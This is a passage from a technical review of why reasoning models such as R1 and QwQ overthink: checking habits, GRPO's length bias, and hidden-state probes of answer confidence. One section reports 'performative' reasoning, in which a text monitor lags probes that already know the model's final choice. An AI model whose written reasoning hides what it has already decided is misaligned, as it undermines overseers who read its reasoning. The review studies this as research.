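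A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states could tell right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the classifier's direction to the hidden states could make the model misjudge both right and wrong attempts. Lee and colleagues then examined the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. When the model reached the right result, 33 of its 576 heads put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number in the prompt. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognizing a correct solution.

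In CountDown, the model compares each attempt with the target, and the result decides whether it keeps searching. The same training method that gave R1-Zero its long traces produced this model, which checks every attempt once and stops when one succeeds. But the CountDown prompt states the target, so a check is quick and conclusive. Most mathematics problems don't give a target, so a model can check an answer many times without settling whether it is correct.

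Lee and colleagues found similar components in Qwen2.5-3B before the reinforcement learning and in the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1. A survey by Hu and colleagues also reports work suggesting that base models already contain internal directions for backtracking, which later training uses. This evidence suggests that reasoning models inherit the ability to check from their base models and learn when to use it during later training.

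### Questions that cannot be answered

Pure habit would produce much the same checking on every question. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested reasoning models on questions that lack a necessary fact. One asks how far James runs in a week if he runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, without giving the length of a sprint. These are the averages for R1 and its 32-billion-parameter distilled version on GSM8K problems:

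| Per response | R1, complete question | R1, missing premise | Distilled model, complete question | Distilled model, missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,226 | 3,246 | 519 | 2,302 |
| Uses of "wait" | 3.5 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 19.7 |
| Uses of "alternatively" | 1.7 | 16.9 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Uses of "check" | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A fixed routine can't explain why the distilled model used "wait" less than once per complete question but about twenty times when a premise was missing. R1's use of "alternatively" rose tenfold when a premise was missing, while its use of "check" rose by only half, so it was mostly trying new interpretations rather than repeating its usual checks. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens whether or not a premise was missing.

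On the incomplete GSM8K questions, 95.5% of R1's traces expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average at the second step. Yet R1 declined to answer only 16.5% of the questions. A learned habit could explain this gap if R1's training traces rarely ended without an answer. A confidence threshold could also explain it, because no answer to an incomplete question would justify enough confidence.

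Fan and colleagues also showed that a model can learn this behaviour from a few examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, on 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. It then wrote much longer responses to both complete and incomplete GSM8K questions and was less likely to decline to answer the incomplete ones.

Other evidence also shows that checking responds to the problem. Dang and colleagues, for example, found longer traces when a model's first guess was far from its reasoned answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces on puzzles. On simple puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately harder puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and mostly found the right one late. Some of the variation may still come from training, since Hu and colleagues cite a study in which trace length often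 reflected how close a problem was to the training data more than how hard it was.

A looser version of the explanation fits these results better. A model may learn to keep checking when its text contains certain cues, such as two conflicting results or a question with no clear answer. Checking could then vary a lot between problems even if the model never estimates how likely its answer is to be right. But a researcher could explain almost any result this way by proposing another cue.

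### Ignoring a correct solution

The cue version predicts that a model may doubt a correct solution if the surrounding text looks like an unfinished search. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues inserted reference solutions into traces on AIME 2024, after each of the model's own thoughts in turn. If the model had already begun thinking, they opened the solution with "Alternatively". They saw only two cases in which a model reached a point after which it consistently accepted the solution, one of them after 17 thoughts.

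On the problem that all three models failed to solve, one model settled on the right answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens after the inserted solution. Its trace gives the remaining time as the reason for the choice. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues think models may delay committing to an answer until they have written a certain number of tokens. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they say rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

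The experiment opened the solution with "alternatively", which may have contributed to the models' doubt. In a reasoning trace, that word usually introduces a tentative attempt, which the model often drops, so the experiment presented the solution in a form that the models had learned to question. Varying only the opening word would show how much this matters. The models also wrote far more extra text on some problems than on others. If they were only following a routine, the problem should have made little difference, so they probably also had trouble understanding some of the solutions.

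### Why a habit would cause switching

The habit explanation applies to switching in much the same way as to checking. Traces contain many changes of approach, and a model trained on them learns to write "alternatively" at the end of a stretch of work. On an easy problem, the model already has an answer by then, so switching only uses extra tokens, but on a hard problem it may abandon an unfinished line of thought that would have succeeded.

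If the model switched at a fixed rate, right and wrong traces of the same length would contain about the same number of switches. *Don't Overthink it* compared traces of similar length and found that the correct ones backtracked less in almost all cases. A self-reinforcing habit could produce this pattern, because a chance early switch would make later ones more likely and leave less room to finish any idea. But a model with no workable idea would also switch more often, as R1 did on the questions with missing premises.

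Wang and colleagues penalized switching words, but this barely improved R1's accuracy, which suggests that the habit was not the main cause of its errors. A learned habit may therefore explain much of the extra text on easy problems, while many of the switches on hard problems probably happen because the model is stuck.

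## Explanation three: training rewarded longer answers

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as DeepSeek trained it, and teams that copied the training method saw the same growth. Many researchers took this as a sign that the models were learning to reflect. The length explanation attributes the growth to the training itself and makes two separate claims. The first is that the reward has no penalty for length, so extra checks don't lower the model's score. The second is that the formula for turning rewards into changes in the model favours long text, whatever the reward is.

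### A reward with no token price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used a typical reward for mathematics, which is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A correct response of 300 tokens therefore earns the same reward as one of 3,000.

Even a very small penalty per token would make a difference. Kang and colleagues found that reflection raised Qwen3-8B's reward on MATH500 by 0.052 per problem and used about 2,345 tokens. Any penalty above 0.052/2,345, or about 0.00002 per token, would outweigh that gain.

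But even without a length penalty, the reward pushes responses to grow only if longer ones are more often right, which depends on the training problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained an image-and-text model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on two sets of data. Responses shrank when the model trained only on ViRL39K, which mixes mathematics with science, social science and questions about charts and diagrams. When the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics questions with whole-number answers, responses grew, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning those questions require.

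Training did penalize length, but only near the limit. For this model, the penalty started at 3,584 tokens and rose to 0.3 at the maximum of 4,096.

Training that did not penalize length could also preserve a habit the model already had. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found words such as "wait" and "verify" in its responses. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

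### How GRPO weights each token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common method for reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each question and changes the model to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

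The loss is $-J$. $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model gives token $t$, divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1, and clipping removes any benefit from moving it more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 in the intended direction.

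At the start of an update, every token in response $i$ therefore has a weight proportional to $A_i/L_i$. Suppose two responses in a group of ten are right. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right response has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.5. Two possible lengths give these weights:

| Response | Advantage | Length in tokens | Weight per token |
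|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | −0.5 | 200 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong, long | −0.5 | 2,000 | −0.00025 |
| Right, short | +2 | 200 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | +2 | 2,000 | +0.001 |

When one wrong response is ten times as long as another, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. When both responses are right, training raises the probability of each token in the short one ten times as strongly as in the long one. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours long wrong answers and short right ones.

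### Where the bias comes from

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object to this argument in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. A longer response has a smaller weight on each token but more tokens, so its total weight can stay the same. Both wrong responses in the table, for example, have a total weight of −0.5.

The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, resolves this. Give every possible response $o$ a fixed score $f(o)$, and let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that the model writes it. The model's average score rises fastest in the direction

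$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(o)\,\nabla \log \pi(o)\big].$$

Since $\log \pi(o)$ is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, every token should get the full weight $f(o)$, however long the response is. GRPO instead gives each token $A/L$. Apart from clipping, this is the same as scoring a whole response by its advantage divided by its length. Lengthening a response from 200 tokens to 2,000 raises the score of a wrong answer from −0.0025 to −0.00025 and lowers the score of a right answer from 0.01 to 0.001. Liu and colleagues' conclusion holds, but it does not follow from the token weights alone.

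In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the bias to GRPO spreading credit evenly over the tokens of a response, whatever each one contributed. They argue that this makes GRPO equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with the wrong ones counted negatively. But equal credit alone does not favour length. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no penalty for length, every token leads to the same final reward, so the policy gradient theorem gives them all the same weight. Without the division by response length, a wrong answer scores −0.5 at any length.

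Fatemi and colleagues point to the token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes that token less likely, so the model learns not to stop there. The same update also makes every earlier token less likely, and each of those continued the response. If all responses had the same advantage and GRPO did not divide by length, these two effects would cancel on average. Dividing by length prevents this because it gives the most weight per token to short responses, which ended early.

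The same division appears outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model to predict the reward. All five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because all texts have the same length.

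For PPO with this division, Fatemi and colleagues prove that the average loss is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $T$ is the length, $R$ is the final reward minus the second model's prediction, and $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how far credit reaches back from the end. With $R = -0.5$ and the common value $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 0.05 at 200 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000. The model can therefore reduce its loss by failing at greater length.

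One experiment tested this by training the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 on only four olympiad problems, chosen because the model never solved them. The reward was always −0.5, so longer responses could not earn more. The responses still grew, and the loss fell as they got longer. This is the clearest evidence that the training method can lengthen responses without making them more accurate, though four problems the model never solves are very different from a normal training set.

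### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues call their corrected method Dr. GRPO. It removes the division by length and also the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both the original and corrected methods and tested the resulting models on five benchmarks.

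Responses got longer as the training reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. The same difference appeared in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the length term. Some growth remains without that term, which fits the idea that longer reasoning earned more reward.

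*R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths for GRPO on the first 100 test questions of GSM8K. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, right answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The increase is in the expected direction, but it is small and based on few wrong answers.

The bias seems to matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct responses with training only on incorrect ones. The performance trends were the same with standard GRPO and with Liu and colleagues' correction.

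### Low accuracy and high accuracy

If GRPO lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, average length should depend on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set, which produces many wrong responses, lengthens responses until the model can solve most of the questions. Liu, Yin and colleagues make the more general claim that low accuracy in a training step makes responses longer and high accuracy makes them shorter.

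Counting the wrong responses is not enough to establish this, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If two of ten responses are right, for example, their advantages of +2 each balance the −0.5 of each of the eight wrong ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues recognize this balance and consider the effect of the bias on GRPO training "not very significant".

Accuracy can still affect average length if the model learns to change the length of right and wrong answers separately. Suppose training adds 100 tokens to each wrong answer and removes 100 from each right one. With two right answers out of ten, the average length rises by 60 tokens, and with eight right it falls by 60. The average starts to fall once more than half the answers are right, which fits the claim that growth lasts until the model solves most of its questions. Real changes in length will rarely be this symmetrical.

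The rule fails at the extremes, such as when every response in a group is wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so GRPO has no reward signal to learn from. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on problems the model could not solve, the reward and the main part of the loss stayed at zero. The shortest responses then became much shorter, which they attribute to an additional loss term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

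The two sides are unbalanced in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later variant that uses one probability ratio for a whole response and so clips whole responses at a time. Liu, Yin and colleagues explain that, with the clipping limits used in practice, GSPO discards more wrong responses than right ones. The right responses then dominate each update, and the division by length pushes them to become shorter. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses became much shorter under GSPO and longer under GRPO, with only the loss changed.

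Their remedy multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. With this change, responses grew faster than under GSPO, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 2.9% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9% higher for a 30-billion-parameter one. Removing the division restrained length in Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiments but increased it under GSPO. The formula predicts both results if wrong answers drove the growth under GRPO and right answers drove the shrinkage under GSPO.

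### When GRPO drives length towards zero

The most direct counterexample to this explanation comes from audio. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for 400 steps to answer multiple-choice questions about sounds, speech and music. The baseline, plain GRPO, rewarded only correct answers and the required format, with no per-token penalty. After a brief plateau, its response length fell steadily and was close to zero by the end.

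Accuracy still improved. On one benchmark, MMAU, it rose from 65.2% before training to 75.2% after. In one example, the trained model's whole justification was one sentence restating a wrong option.

Removing the length penalty is therefore not enough to make a model write more. The model's accuracy was above half before training, so the drop in response length fits the claim that high accuracy shortens responses. It also fits a simpler explanation, that reasoning didn't help much on these questions and short answers were right as often as long ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Yu and colleagues write the GRPO formula without the division by length, so it is unclear whether their software applied it.

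In their other runs, the reward strongly affected response length. When they added a reward for meeting criteria about the quality of the reasoning, responses kept getting longer because longer ones met more criteria. Adding a small penalty for each token kept the length stable and gave the best accuracy, 78.0% on MMAU. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions in at most 1,024 tokens, and a model has more to gain from writing at length on competition mathematics.

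### Checking after a correct answer

Dividing by length is a poor explanation for overthinking because the formula favours short correct answers, and QwQ's thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3 were all correct. Liu and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, suggest that Dr. GRPO reduces overthinking. Their evidence is that wrong answers became shorter, but Chen and colleagues' measure of overthinking counts surplus text only in responses that contain a correct answer.

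Defenders of the explanation could reply that a model doesn't know whether its answer is right. If training discourages it from stopping on wrong answers, it may learn to keep going on all of them. The formula makes this less likely than it sounds. Suppose the two right responses in the group of ten have 500 tokens each and the eight wrong ones have 1,000. Adding up advantage divided by length over the group gives

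$$\frac{2 \times 2}{500} - \frac{8 \times 0.5}{1{,}000} = 0.004.$$

If the model adds a 100-token check to every response without changing any answer, the total falls to 4/600 − 4/1,100, or about 0.003, so GRPO would discourage the check. This result depends on right responses being shorter, and they usually are. In Fatemi and colleagues' measurements on MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 averaged 3,204 tokens when right and 10,436 when wrong. Wrong answers from two ordinary models were also longer, by a factor of about two instead of three. Much of the gap may come from harder problems, but Wang and colleagues found that the shortest of several responses to the same problem was more often right.

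If wrong responses are the shorter ones, the routine check instead raises the total from −0.004 to about −0.003. Wrong responses could be shorter early in training, when a model might guess quickly. The model could then learn to check everything and keep the habit later, but this is speculation.

A better reply is that the reward did not penalise extra tokens. It favoured checks because they correct some errors, and it did not discourage the many checks that only confirm the answer. This fits the growth in length that remained in Liu and colleagues' experiments after they removed the division. It would also allow very long reflection for a small gain in accuracy, which Kang and colleagues measured. It is less convincing for 2 plus 3, where the first answer was almost certainly right and left checks nothing to correct. There the model probably carried over a routine that had helped on harder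 problems, as the habit explanation proposes.

### Why a model would keep switching

Training that rewarded longer answers can explain why a stuck model keeps trying new approaches. Stopping with a guess usually gets no reward, and continuing carries no penalty, so another approach is worth trying even if it is unlikely to work.

Dividing by length would strengthen this tendency. QwQ's response to the ellipse problem illustrates the effect, though Alibaba may not have trained QwQ with GRPO. If the model had stopped after its first thought, at token 411, and guessed wrongly, an advantage of −0.5 would have given each token a weight of −0.0012. At the response's actual length of 7,681 tokens, the same advantage gives each token a weight of −0.000065, about a nineteenth as much. Training would barely discourage any single "alternatively" in such a response.

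However, when extra tokens carry no penalty, a model can finish its current line of thought as easily as it can start another. The explanation shows why a failing response runs long and has room for many switches, but it doesn't explain why the model would abandon a promising idea. Wang and colleagues' figures also suggest that length doesn't fully explain the switching. On AIME 2024, wrong responses had 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches. If the second figure counts switches per response, wrong responses had about 1.6 times as many switches per token.

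## Does the model know its answer is correct when it first reaches it?

The three explanations differ on how confident a model is when it first writes the right answer. Under the acceptance-threshold explanation, its confidence is still too low for it to stop. Under the other two, it may already be as confident as it will ever be. If a model is already confident, low confidence can't be why it keeps reasoning.

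A model's written statements about its own certainty are unreliable, since R1 often reopened questions it had just called settled. The probabilities a model gives its answer tokens are more useful. Nemotron kept writing long after its confidence, measured this way, reached 0.95. Hosseini and colleagues report that reasoning past such points improved the answer little on average. Other researchers have looked for confidence in the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

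### How a probe works

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, such as whether an answer is right, while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The researcher trains the probe on labelled examples and tests it on new ones. Success shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may still make no use of it.

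Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If a probe scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones at 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

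AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A stopping rule also needs the probe to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct.

### Probing each candidate answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new path, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the candidate answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe received only the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the piece, and a linear probe was often enough to predict whether the answer was right.

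The text reports an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.1 for every probe, but the tables include an AUROC of 0.67 and three calibration errors of 0.13 or 0.14. The best AUROC, over 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, is based on 104 candidate answers from 25 problems.

Probes transferred well between similar tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on MATH. On KnowLogic's logic questions, the GSM8K probe scored only 0.56. If the probe detects a general signal of correctness, that signal doesn't carry over from arithmetic to logic.

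Zhang and colleagues also found a signal before the model had written its answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy a tenth of the way into a piece was 14 points below its peak of 79%. This is weak evidence, because about 77% of that model's candidate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak.

They then used the probe to decide when to stop the model. On MATH, ending the trace at the first answer that scored above 0.85 cut tokens by about 24% and left accuracy at 88.2%, against 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% without lowering accuracy. Stopping every trace after the same number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for a similar number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is right but fails to use the information.

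But the savings are smaller than the surplus, which Min and colleagues put at 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures, but it suggests that the probe's confidence was often not yet high when the answer first appeared. It remains possible that the model produced the remaining surplus because it was not yet confident in its answer.

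Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic search game with explicit backtracking. Linear probes on its hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace. But shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions did not consistently improve the model's answers, and neither did shifting them along directions optimized to do so.

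Lee and colleagues got a different result in a similar game, where disabling three attention heads stopped their model from recognizing a correct solution. The experiments test different things, because a signal can control whether a model accepts an attempt without helping it find a better one. Nwadike and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that the signal affects when the model stops.

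### The final answer appears in the activations before the text

Most of the models Zhang and colleagues studied are small. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond take several steps to answer.

The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice from each part of the trace in three ways. The first was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far. It reached 88% accuracy, while a linear probe on a single token reached 32%, little better than chance. The second was a forced answer, where the model has to answer at that point in the trace. The third was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace and either named the answer the model seemed to be heading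 for or reported that this was unclear.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how the probe and the monitor gained accuracy over the trace. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA-Diamond ones was much weaker. The larger R1 models also settled earlier on MMLU, presumably because they already knew more of the answers.

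One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe had over 90% confidence in option B before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

The probe predicts which option the model will choose, not whether that option is right, so the case against a threshold is incomplete. A model that is only 60% sure of B will still answer B if every other option looks worse. A probe could then be almost certain of the choice even though the model had good reason to keep checking.

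Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the difference they measured is smaller than that suggests. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. These traces had 0.020 of these events per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The events were therefore about half as common when the probe was confident throughout.

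The timing was even less consistent. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, the changes of course sometimes came before the shift. The results also varied with the window size and the threshold for a large shift.

Using the probe to stop early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy, according to the abstract. In the body of the paper, stopping R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping it at 80% saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, each keeping 97% of the original accuracy. Stopping early can lose accuracy when R1 would have corrected itself later. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that fits Python 2, but R1 corrected the answer at step 38, when its reasoning took into account that the question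 was about Python 3.

### Searching for shorter traces

Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. Their evidence comes from decoding, not from probes. They kept four unfinished traces at once instead of one. At each position, they extended each trace with its eight most probable next tokens and kept the best four of the 32 results. The search ended when the end-of-thinking token ranked high enough among a trace's eight candidates.

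They compared two ways of choosing the best four. One used only the probability of the newest token, and the other used the average log-probability of the whole trace so far. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on 100 problems from MATH500:

| How the software chose tokens | End-of-thinking token had to rank in the top | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | n/a | 84% | 3,126 |
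| Newest token | 8 | 79% | 1,712 |
| Newest token | 6 | 82% | 2,022 |
| Newest token | 4 | 89% | 2,176 |
| Whole trace | 8 | 92% | 2,213 |
| Whole trace | 6 | 92% | 2,221 |
| Whole trace | 4 | 91% | 2,212 |

With whole-trace scoring, the required rank made almost no difference because the end-of-thinking token usually ranked first when it appeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is confident about ending its good, short traces, and that ordinary sampling rarely finds them because it uses only next-token probabilities.

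The baseline may be too weak. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 1, which produces unlikely tokens more often than the 0.6 Boppana and colleagues used for R1. In Huang and colleagues' main results, the same model scores 91.6% on all 500 problems, about the same as the search, though with longer responses. The search also ends when the first of its four traces finishes, which is a little like sampling several responses and keeping the shortest. Keeping the shortest response raised R1's accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and it doesn't require the model to recognize a correct answer.

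The search shows that the model gives fairly high probability to shorter traces that end in a correct answer. The end-of-thinking token can still have a low probability at any single position, which is consistent with the termination circuit described earlier. The search does not use the answer, so it cannot show that the model recognizes its first correct one.

### The difficulty confound

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) argues that many probe results reveal little about how a particular attempt is going. A model usually gets easy problems right and hard ones wrong, so a probe that only recognizes hard problems will score well on a test that mixes easy and hard ones, even if it learns nothing from the model's reasoning.

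Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, using 192,315 published R1 responses to 91,573 problems. He predicted whether each response was correct from the share of the problem's other responses that were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other response. This predictor doesn't use the trace, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that published probes report. On GPQA-Diamond, with a different model, its AUROC was 0.917.

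A formula shows why. Let $\lambda$ be the share of right-and-wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same problem. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

A score based only on the problem gives every attempt at it the same value, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If its AUROC between problems is 0.9 and 5% of the pairs share a problem, the pooled AUROC is still 0.88. When a study has one response per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC doesn't compare attempts at the same problem.

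Bulut then rebuilt a probe published by Joey David in 2025, which predicted success from the first few tokens of a trace. He used 128 MATH problems with 256 responses each from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. Four tokens into the trace, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong responses, its AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens. Even the pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, so the probe may have been picking up information about the question.

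Probes trained to separate attempts at the same problem did slightly better, reaching 0.556 at 32 tokens. Most of the clear signal came from three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with hardly any reasoning.

### What the control threatens

The control is most damaging to probes that read the opening tokens and compare single attempts at different problems. Zhang and colleagues' probes are less vulnerable because they read the hidden state at a stated answer, and one trace can contain both right and wrong answers. But their main evaluation includes neither a question-only baseline nor a comparison of answers to the same problem. Their 8-billion-parameter model produced 3,380 candidate answers to 491 MATH test problems, or about seven per problem. If these were spread evenly, at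 most about 0.3% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer would come from the same problem, so the 0.84 would mostly reflect comparisons between answers to different problems.

Successful early stopping with the probe doesn't show that the model knows its answer is correct either. A probe that measured only difficulty would stop at the first answer on easy problems and let the model continue on hard ones, which could save tokens and beat a rule that treats all problems alike. Bulut predicts that adding the two controls would substantially shrink the reported gaps, but he has not run that test and says his results do not overturn the work on intermediate answers.

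Other evidence suggests that hidden states carry some information about the attempt itself, beyond the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. When answers to all questions were compared together, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. But they could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

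Surface features of the text also account for much of a probe's success. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict whether a trace would end correctly. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked and where it stated its answer, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

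They also looked at wrong traces in which one bad step had made recovery very unlikely. For the larger model, the probe still gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. Hidden states that look confident in a wrong trace would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop. In any case, a forecast of the final outcome is not enough to decide when to stop, because the decision also depends on how good the current answer is, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.

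Boppana and colleagues' main finding still holds under the difficulty control, because a probe can't predict the model's choice of A, B, C or D from the question's difficulty alone. Their comparison of high-confidence traces with the rest is more vulnerable, since the high-confidence traces probably come from easier questions, which may need fewer corrections whatever the model's confidence. The measurements based on forced answers don't use a probe, so the control doesn't affect them.

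### Comparing a partial trace with a fresh start

Bulut used a second control to test the idea that traces contain breakthroughs. Researchers often look for breakthroughs by cutting a trace at many points, letting the model continue from each, and finding where the continuations start to succeed. But the continuations may start to succeed only because the remaining work has become short enough to fit within the token limit.

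His restart control compares each continuation with new attempts that get the same total number of tokens. If a model has written 3,072 tokens and may write 1,024 more, the fair comparison is a new attempt with 4,096. He tested two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems each. The partial trace gave the model a clear advantage over new attempts in only one of the 178 model-problem pairs.

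The partial traces saved tokens. Continuing from them beat restarting in all nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly, all of them from Ministral. But in 11 of 13 cases, including those nine, a fresh attempt with the largest token allowance he tested also reached the success rate he required.

A forced answer is an extreme version of the same measurement, since it leaves almost no tokens for further work. The first correct forced answer therefore shows when the model has done enough of the calculation, which is not necessarily a moment of insight. The results also suggest that a model that underthinks by dropping a sound approach usually loses the tokens it spent on that approach but can still reach the solution another way. That fits what Li and colleagues found in their puzzles.

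### Consequences for the three explanations

Results on easy recall questions count against the acceptance-threshold explanation. In about two-fifths of R1's MMLU traces, the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout, and in the "New World Order" example three rounds of checking did not move it. Checks that leave confidence unchanged cannot be what brings the model to the threshold. However, the probe may track which option the model chooses, not its confidence that the option is right. The threshold explanation remains plausible on GPQA-Diamond, where the probe and the text moved together.

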